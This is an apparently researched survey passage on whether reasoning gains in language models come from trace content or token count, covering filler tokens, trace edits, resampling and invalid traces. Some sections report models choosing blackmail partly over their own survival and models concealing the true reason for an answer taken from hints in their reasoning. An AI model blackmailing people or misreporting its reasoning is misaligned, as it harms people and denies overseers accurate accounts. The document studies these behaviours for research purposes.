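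Another experiment suggests that the planning gains depend on what happens while the model writes its trace. Senthil Kumar took cases that passed in one mode and failed in the other, and copied parts of the network's internal state from the successful run into the failed one. The copied state came from the point after the model had read the prompt but before it had written anything. At least one such copy worked in 52% of the precision failures but only 31% of the planning failures. If reading the prompt in reasoning mode were enough, more of the planning failures should have recovered. However, the copying went in opposite directions for the two groups, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

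The overall effect of reasoning also depends on the test. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which uses similar instructions in 14 Indian languages, reasoning improved the accuracy of nearly all sizes of Qwen3 by about 5 to 8 points. The effect on precision also varies between models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks that depend on single characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on or off.

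## Does the content of the tokens matter, or only their number?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, give a model the extra forward passes of a chain of thought without any useful text to read back. Researchers compare the model's results with filler tokens to its results when it answers directly and when it writes a real chain of thought.

If filler tokens helped as much as a real reasoning trace, the words in the trace would not matter, and decomposition could not explain the gain. If filler did not help, the gain might come entirely from the trace's content, or the model might never have learned to use the extra forward passes. A result in between would roughly divide the gain between content and extra computation.

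Filler tokens only roughly separate the effect of content from the effect of token count, because they add only computation that the network can do in parallel. Long sequential calculations depend on intermediate results written out as tokens, so a filler experiment includes the benefit of those calculations in the effect of content.

### From no gain to a small one

Pfau and colleagues report that in 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests of mathematics and question answering when they used filler tokens than when they answered directly. To find out whether a transformer could use filler at all, they trained a small one, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on two artificial tasks.

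In the first task, the network reads a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and decides whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in both digit positions. In this list, 75, 22 and 13 do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, but each filler dot can hold the sum of one of the 66 pairs, and the next layer can check for a third number that completes it. The network got every answer right with filler, but without it failed on the longer lists even after five times as many training steps. On the second task, which involves matching pairs of disguised numbers, it reached 94% with filler.

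The network learned to use the dots only when it also trained on chains of thought that listed the sums of all the pairs, which it could work out independently of one another. It did not learn to use them from chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

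Some later models do benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem, without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. He compiled a new set because the model answered 80% to 90% of the better-known problems without reasoning, however hard they were, which suggests it had memorised them. The prompt included ten solved examples, and he began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it could only fill in a number.

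Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems directly, 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. Counting to 300 therefore added 5.8 points, about 13% of the 45.4 points that reasoning added. Dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem five times worked about as well as counting. More filler would not have closed the gap to real reasoning, since counting to 30 already raised the score to 49.0% and counting to 3,000 raised it only to 50.2%.

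Among other models, Gemini 3 Pro gained about seven points from filler on these problems and GPT-5.2 gained two, while GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 showed no measurable gain. On a separate set of generated sums, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%.

The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler might help only with that. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked questions that link facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% with two linked facts and from 18% to 34% with three. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted every response with visible reasoning as wrong, but he warns that some of the others may have used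 hidden reasoning. Opus 4's reasoning can be switched off, and filler raised its score from 17% to 31% with two facts, but only from 5% to 7% with three.

### What the network does at the dots

Greenblatt could measure only the answers of these models, because their developers do not release the weights. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they answered without a chain of thought. Filler helped both models, but how much depended on the task. When the models had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains were larger on problems that required following a chain of equations from a given value to the one in the question, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2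 from 18% to 36%.

At each dot, the researchers applied the network's last step early to convert its internal state into the tokens it most resembled. In the additions, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the researchers could still read both facts but not the sum, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

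A readable number could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted stored activations, the values that later positions use when attending to an earlier token. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another asks the same about Beethoven (149). They ran the first question but replaced only the activations at the dots with those from the second. If the dots were just padding, the answer should have stayed at 128.

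In 500 such pairs, DeepSeek V3 gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often, that answer only became more likely, typically rising from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might produce. In the chains of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the answer in about 35% of cases, usually to one that was wrong for both questions. The activations at the dots therefore influence the answer, although it usually stays the same.

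The location of the information matters too. In the problems that added two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the full effect, while transplanting the other 41 produced much less. A general disturbance of the network is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Filler also seems to work differently from a chain of thought. With filler, the intermediate values in the equations appeared in the same order from layer to layer as in a single pass, but spread out over the dots. With a chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is a visual comparison on one task, but it agrees with the theory that filler lets a network do more computation in parallel but no more in sequence.

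### Does filler just change how the model reads the prompt?

Almost any change to a prompt can change a language model's accuracy, so filler might help without giving the model any time to work on the question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long rows of slashes before the question, where the model can't work on it yet because it can attend only to earlier tokens. Scores still rose by 0.2 to 5.2 points in all six models on both sets of mathematics problems.

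Shi and colleagues explain this as a side effect of attention. The slashes take a little attention away from the meaningful tokens and shift the attention output in a constant direction, so that fewer activations in the network's first layer are close to zero. The researchers got similar gains by moving these activations away from zero directly, without adding tokens. But the gains are uncertain. The largest was on the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so 5.2 points over five runs is about eight more correct answers out of 150. The effect also depends on the number of slashes, and choosing a number that works would produce some improvement by chance.

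Several controls on the larger models count against the objection. A reader suggested to Greenblatt that the wording of his prompt might explain the gain, so he tried other versions on Opus 4.5. Promising the model 300 filler tokens and then leaving them out gave 45.8%, almost the same as direct answering. Including the filler without explaining it gave 50.4%, and describing it as a distraction gave 51.1%. The gain therefore depended on the tokens being present, and hardly at all on how the prompt described them.

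Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also tested whether the position of the filler matters. With the word "pause" repeated after the question, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points in four-digit multiplication and 6.7 in longer arithmetic. With the filler before the question, it gained 1.6 points in multiplication and lost 1.6 in arithmetic, though both changes could be noise. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain in their models when the filler came first. Together with the transplants, these results are strong evidence that these models use the filler to work on the particular question.

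This isn't true of every model, however. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B multiply numbers without any solved examples in the prompt. It scored 57.3% when it answered directly and 60.9% with filler tokens. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, it still scored 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something like the effect Shi and colleagues describe.

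The type of filler can also matter, which would not happen if only the number of passes counted. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 types, including lists of animals, digits of pi and random tokens. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5 to some extent. With Qwen3-235B, the types that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples were the ones that helped most when it had several. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruit, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model interprets its task, and a study that tests only one type may give a misleading result.

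Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found many gains from filler of between 3 and 11 points, but several models did not benefit. Their largest figure, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in arithmetic, is unreliable. That model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses, despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those responses, which probably left mostly the easier problems. They say the gains from filler are small compared with those from a real chain of thought on the same problems.

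### Longer traces with the same plan

Real traces also contain text that adds little, so researchers can test the value of length without using filler. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same mathematics problems many times. For each model, they paired a short solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. They used a language model to compare the plans and hid the numbers from it.

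Models tend to write more on attempts that are going badly, so long solutions look worse than they are unless the plans are matched. When they were matched, length made almost no difference in 13 reasoning models from various developers, whose longer solutions were correct 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter ones. In five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, longer solutions were correct 1.9 points more often. Models without training for reasoning did not clearly benefit from length on these problems, though some did on easier ones.

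Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text in the longer solutions, without telling it which solutions were correct. In the DeepSeek models, longer solutions that succeeded where the short one failed were more likely to contain a check, such as putting the answer back into the equation. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference in any group. So where length helped, it seems to have done so by letting the model check its work.

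This comparison tests only the passes that a model adds to an already complete solution, so the passes in the short solution may still be essential. Wang and Reid therefore ran a separate experiment that included a condition with no solution. They had a language model rewrite the reference solutions to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, at several lengths. They then gave six models, including the one that rewrote the solutions, a solution without its last step and asked for the answer.

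A short explanation of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answering. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points, and lowered it in three of the six models. A fuller explanation of roughly the same length as the padded one beat it in every model, by 2 to 25 points. Mistral-7B gained the most from the fuller explanation, nearly 30 points over the short one, and padding alone produced about a sixth of that gain.

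These results are strong evidence that content matters, but the experiment's design favoured that result. The six models read a correct, nearly complete solution written by someone else, which is more help than they would get from their own attempts. They also had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the models that gain from filler in Greenblatt's tests are much stronger.

The wording of a solution has some effect even when the steps stay the same. When Wang and Reid rewrote models' own solutions in fuller prose, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points, and the improvement depended on which model did the rewriting. But on StrategyQA, which tests common-sense reasoning, longer explanations lowered the scores of two of four models.

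### How much each explanation can cover

Few filler studies also report how the same model does with full reasoning. A simple substitute is to calculate what share of a model's errors disappears when it gets filler:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | With filler | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 11% |
| Four-digit multiplication | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 35% |
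| Two linked facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 26% |
| Three linked facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| Adding two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | 4% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% | 43% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% | 22% |

If full reasoning removed every error, the last column would also be filler's share of the gain from reasoning. Full reasoning probably comes close to that for multiplication and the equations, which a strong model should nearly always get right when it writes out the steps. If reasoning leaves some errors, filler's share is a little larger than the column shows. For the competition problems, it is 13% rather than 11%.

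In one of the models that uses filler best, the extra passes alone thus account for about an eighth of the gain in competition mathematics, and for up to about two fifths of the gain on tasks that suit filler. In many other models, they account for little or none of the gain. The higher figures come from tasks that researchers designed to have a few short steps, so the lower ones are a better guide to ordinary problems. Part of this contribution may come from changes in how the model reads the prompt, though the test that put filler before the question suggests that this part is small for Opus 4.5.

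Models might do better with filler if trained to use it. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of examples, but neither method produced an advantage that lasted when they tested the model afterwards. A result from one model is not enough to rule out that such training could help, but it is consistent with the difficulty that Pfau and colleagues had with their small network.

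The rest of the gain, about seven eighths in the competition problems, depends on what the tokens contain. It can't all be attributed to decomposition, because a trace contains stored results, checks and rejected attempts as well as any division of the problem into parts, and replacing the trace with filler removes all of them at once.

### What a filler test of creative work would look like

Nobody seems to have published a filler experiment on stories, lists of ideas or puzzles that need insight. The closest test, *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* (2026), used ordinary prose, and its author describes it as a failure. The author took four models that had learned only to predict text, and repeated every token in the input to give the network an extra pass before each new word. After further training on text in this form, the models were hardly any better at predicting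 news articles, podcast transcripts and other writing, though one DeepSeek model improved marginally. The training was limited, and predicting someone else's next word is different from writing well, so the result is weak evidence about creative quality.

Filler tokens would probably improve short stories very little. In the mathematics experiments, the model has to answer in a few tokens, so 300 extra positions are a huge increase. A 500-word story already takes hundreds of passes through the model, and the model can use all the earlier ones when it chooses the next word. Removing the trace from the Olmo 3 Think model also lowered the quality of its stories by only 4%, so there is very little gain for either the content or the number of tokens to explain.

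Insight puzzles and lists of ideas would make better tests, because reasoning helps more with both. A researcher could use an open model such as Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that does better with filler when its own reasoning is off, and give it each prompt in five forms:

- with no trace;
- with filler after the prompt;
- with the same filler before the prompt;
- with a trace that the model wrote for a different prompt;
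- with the model's own trace for this prompt.

The filler before the prompt would show whether the model is merely reacting to a strange input. The borrowed trace might contain general advice, such as avoiding the first idea that comes to mind, which could help with any prompt. If it worked as well as the model's own trace, the gain would come from that advice and not from solving parts of this particular task. Testing this matters more in creative work than in mathematics.

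On the CresOWLve puzzles, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 21% to 53%. If filler provided 13% of a similar gain, it would add about four points, which a test the size of Greenblatt's could detect. Filler's share might be larger on the Remote Associates Test. Finding one word that fits *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake* means comparing many candidates with three cues, and a network could do much of that in parallel, as one did with the sums of pairs.

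For lists of ideas, the researcher would count how many ideas the model gives before it repeats itself and measure how much separate sessions differ. With filler, the model has no draft to check against its earlier ideas, so it would have to make the comparison in its internal state. If lists were longer with the model's own trace but not with filler or a borrowed trace, that would be good evidence that the drafts themselves make the lists longer.

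## If the trace is changed, does the answer change?

Editing part of a trace can show which content a model uses more precisely than filler can. When researchers insert, remove or rewrite sentences, the answer often changes, sometimes drastically. Researchers who check traces step by step also find correct answers after steps that don't support them. These results are compatible because text can influence an answer without being a good argument for it.

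### What an edit can test

Suppose a model grades an essay by filling in a rubric and then giving the total. If a researcher changes one score in the rubric from 2 to 0 and the model continues from there, the total should fall by two points. If the total stays the same, the model probably didn't calculate it from the rubric. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks like this, where a fixed rule links the intermediate text to the answer, so every edit has one correct effect on the answer.

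Almost any damage to a trace can make a model less accurate, if only by confusing it, so an edit is more informative when it implies a particular new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits of this kind and tests whether the model gives the implied answer. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because traces repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after a change to one important step, a model can still recover the correct answer from the others.

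The main weakness of the method is that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Thought Branches*. They used scenarios in which a model sometimes decides to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and inserted sentences into the trace that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or mentions of other options. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from other traces. For the others, they had the model continue its own trace many times and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

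In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model went through with the blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases stopped it completely. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no effect even on the text that came next, compared with 11% of the model's own. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its trace.

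### Hints that models followed and rarely mentioned

Some text inserted into the trace does have a large effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 50 requests, each chosen because one item almost always appears in the answer. For example, Albert Einstein almost always appears when a model is asked to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." They then added a hint to the model's thinking that it should leave this item out, and let the model continue thinking and answer.

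Each hint had an extreme version and a plausible one. In the extreme version, the model had to avoid Einstein because he is human and the model hates humans. In the plausible version, it had to avoid him because pseudoscientific groups have misused his name. Each model answered each request 100 times with no hint and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 answers. The researchers also asked why the model had not mentioned the missing item. They counted a reply as an admission only if it gave the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own.

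| Model | Lists with the item: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Admissions: extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints reduced the item's share by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the models clearly used what was in their thinking. The hints affected R1 less than the other models, and the plausible hint affected it less than the absurd one. The hints probably worked so well because they were direct orders that were easy to carry out, whereas a sentence expressing doubt leaves the decision open.

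The experiment doesn't show that a trace has more influence than other text, since asking a model to leave out Einstein would presumably work too. In a case study, Hao and colleagues put a hint about Abraham Lincoln either in the user's message or in the thinking. The model attributed the hint to the user in the first case, but in the second it wrote that it should avoid Lincoln, as if this were its own decision.

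When asked about the omission, models usually gave a different, respectable reason, such as covering a range of fields. One reply mentioned that the model's private thinking contained an emotional instruction to avoid Einstein, so at least in that case the model still had access to the hint.

The admission rates for R1 are probably too low. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up replies, the same as the number of answers with hints, so they seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the item was still on the list. R1 kept the item in 44% of its lists after a plausible hint. If all its admissions came from the other 56%, it admitted the influence in about 63% of the cases where the hint worked. The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only to about 7%, so the finding that the models rarely admit being influenced by the absurd reasons is solid.

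Hao and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while it gave its explanations. The activity resembled a pattern associated with flattery (correlation up to 0.56) more than patterns associated with dishonesty or malice. This resemblance may be typical of any reply to a user who has pointed out an omission, so it is weak evidence of deception.

These requests resemble creative tasks in that they have no single correct answer, and 13 of the 50 are about cultural works such as novels, films and paintings. But the models only had to recall famous examples, and the researchers deliberately chose requests with very predictable answers, whereas a good divergent task has answers that are hard to predict. The result is most relevant to writing if a model uses its trace to note what to avoid. A model that writes "no twist in which it was all a dream" in its trace will probably follow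 the note, but the study did not test stories, so it doesn't show whether the story would be better as a result.

### Removing failed attempts

Removing text avoids some of the problems of inserting it, because the model wrote everything that remains. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, first analysed traces from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the attempts the model had abandoned. For all ten models, when a model answered the same question 16 times, the traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often correct. Picking the trace with the smallest share out of 64 raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by about 5 to 13 points over a random pick.

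Abandoned steps could still be a symptom rather than a cause of wrong answers, since a model that is struggling with a problem will try more things that fail. To test whether they do harm, the researchers took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace just before or just after a failed attempt and had the model continue eight times from each point. In a third version, they replaced the failed attempt with a short summary.

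| Continuations with the correct answer | Failed attempt kept | Removed | Replaced with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a mistake still biases a model after it has backtracked. But they chose only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Cutting such a trace short brings the model closer to a fresh start, which might raise accuracy wherever the cut is made. They did not test this by removing stretches of the same length that contained no failed attempt.

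The results with summaries partly address this objection. For gpt-oss-120b, adding a summary of the first failed attempt, only a few sentences long, cancelled about four fifths of the gain, although the rest of the trace was identical. For R1, the summaries made little difference, so the shorter trace may account for much of its gain.

If the same thing happens in creative work, a rejected idea may influence later ideas, much as early ideas in a list cause fixation. Searching in a trace would then have a drawback, because rejected ideas stay in the model's context.

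### Which sentences steer the answer

Resampling measures the influence of a sentence without anyone having to write a replacement. The researcher cuts the trace just before the sentence and has the model continue many times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means something else, and the researcher compares their final answers with those the model reaches when the original sentence stays. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define a sentence's importance as

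Σ *q*(*a*) × ln(*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

where *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* with the original sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with a different one. The sum runs over all the answers. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

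Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The traces came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and they averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the most influence. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but had less influence on average.

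In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence of its trace, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and led it to the correct answer. The chance of a correct answer had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at this one. An older method, which interrupts the trace and makes the model answer immediately, misses the importance of this sentence because the model has not yet done the conversion.

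This seems to conflict with Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mostly help models carry out a plan in mathematics, but resampling gives high scores only to steps that can still change the outcome. If a researcher removes a necessary calculation, the model will usually redo it, so the calculation gets a low score. A plan can score higher because it determines which calculations the model does. Bogdan and colleagues also chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where the choice of approach is likely to matter more than on easier ones.

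Plans can also return after a researcher removes them, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea was absent from the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, they tested four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about the model's survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is roughly equivalent to a shift from 50% to 53%. Sentences about planning the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. The simpler method had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

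Influence can also be spread over a whole trace. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and collected 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then put the beginnings of these traces into prompts without the hint. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence was responsible, so editing one sentence at a time would have missed most of the effect. A story's tone might depend on its trace in the same way.

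### A wrong step that leads to the right answer

All these experiments measure the trace's influence on the answer. Trace validity, which is whether the steps are correct and lead to the answer, is a separate property. Suppose a model is asked how many legs three cats and two ducks have. It writes that the cats have 3 × 4 = 12 legs and the ducks have 2 + 2 = 4, and answers 16. The answer is correct, but the step for the ducks is wrong because it adds the number of ducks to the number of legs per duck. With three ducks, the same method would give 5 legs instead of 6.

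Now suppose a researcher changes the 4 to a 5 and has the model answer again:

| Step in the original trace | New answer is 17 | Answer is still 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 | Valid, and the model used it | Valid, but the model did not need it |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Invalid, but the model used it | Invalid, and the model did not need it |

Editing a trace to see whether the answer changes shows which column it belongs in, and checking the arithmetic shows which row. The hint about hating humans belongs at the bottom left because the models usually followed it, even though it is no reason to leave Einstein off a list of scientists.

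### Correct answers after invalid steps

Checking every step is difficult in ordinary language, so researchers have used artificial problems that a program can check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a record of a search by A\*, a standard search method, followed by the path. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. A program could replay a model's trace and find any illegal move.

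Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Of the correct paths, 98% came after a valid trace in mazes without loops, and 81% did in mazes with loops. In a separate test with fewer training examples, the figure was 52% on mazes harder than any in the training data.

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze a trace from a different maze. On new mazes without loops, a model trained this way solved 83%, compared with 80% for a model trained on correct traces and 10% for one trained without traces. On mazes with loops, the model trained on the wrong traces solved 89%, and the one trained on correct traces solved 56%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths then raised the correct-trace model's score on mazes with loops to 89%, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81% to 43%. On mazes without loops,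 that share did not fall. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model's traces less valid as its answers improve.

The maze results suggest that the content of a trace hardly matters. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on artificial school mathematics problems and got a more mixed result. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the researchers tested them on problems with up to 23.

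| Correct answers by traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

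Here, training on traces from other problems worked no better than training without traces, and slightly worse on problems of familiar length. On the longest problems, only models trained on traces with at least some relevant content did clearly better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. This supports the view that written intermediate results help. But the results don't have to be readable. Lightly scrambling the training traces did no harm, even though none of the traces the resulting model wrote passed the checks. This is probably because the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers.

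The model trained on correct traces wrote valid ones for nearly all its correct answers to familiar problems. On the longest problems, however, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. Almost half of these invalid traces had errors of form, mostly text that the program could not read. The rest were well formed but used the wrong quantity, or one that was not in the problem. They preceded 384 of 2,376 correct answers, about one in six. For example, a step might use the number of manatees instead of another quantity that is also 21, much as the mistake about the ducks still gave 4. The researchers don't conclude that chains of thought are useless, since an invalid trace can still help a model compute the answer.

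These models are tiny, and frontier models seem to make such mistakes less often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models looked for the first error in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. In 22 of those, the error did not undermine the answer because the model had corrected it, it concerned a side issue, or it was too small to matter.

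In the other two solutions, the model's argument was wrong and it reached the right answer by luck. One question asked, among other things, whether a certain frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model argued that it goes down because the amplitude of a vibration falls. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass.

Yeadon and colleagues studied solutions that the models wrote in numbered steps for a reader. The models' private traces may be less orderly. The people who settled the final labels knew the correct answers, which could have made them more likely to overlook errors in solutions that reached those answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply the small models' figures to current models.

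### Answers that the trace does not contain

In some traces, the answer doesn't follow from the text. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of letters separated by commas. In the median test, the model lost count at about 50 items. For 77 models that they tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in this limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

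The researchers then read 697 traces that ended in a wrong count, using a language model to help classify them. In 434 of them, or 62%, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a counting method but included no counting, and others contradicted the answer. Of 80 correct counts beyond a model's usual limit, 30 also came after traces with no counting in them. In one trace, a model stopped counting at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct.

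These figures probably exaggerate how often the answer is missing from a trace. Some developers show only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out the counting. The 62% also applies only to failures on an unusually awkward task. A written total helps a model only if it can find where it stopped, and it has nothing to look for when the items are identical. The same models do much better when items have names. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 identical items but could follow a chain of 299 links between different words.

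Some creative problems may be more like counting identical items than following named links. If the search for a punchline is hard to spell out, as Nagarajan and colleagues suggest, a joke's trace could be long and sensible but contain very little of that search.

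## Can a model plan a piece of writing without writing the plan down?

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for unwritten plans. In a couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to lead there naturally. A model could improvise and look for a rhyme only when the line is about to end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. If it chooses the rhyme first without writing any reasoning tokens, the plan must be somewhere in the network.

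At least one model chooses rhyme words before it starts a line. The evidence is mixed for other models and weak for whole stories.

### How researchers look for a plan inside a network

Each layer of a model's network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write later. They can also change the activations and see whether the model writes something different. One way to do this, called steering, is to add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations. Another, called patching, is to replace them with activations from another text, as Brauer and colleagues did at the filler dots.

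A successful probe doesn't show that a model has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal also weren't specific to it. One sentence introduced a "small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

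Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which something in the network represents a later word and causes the model to write it. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

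In the simplest case that meets both conditions, the model plans one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Qwen3-14B got "an" right more than 80% of the time on such sentences, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the representation of the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying it made "an" more likely.

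### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested these links by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

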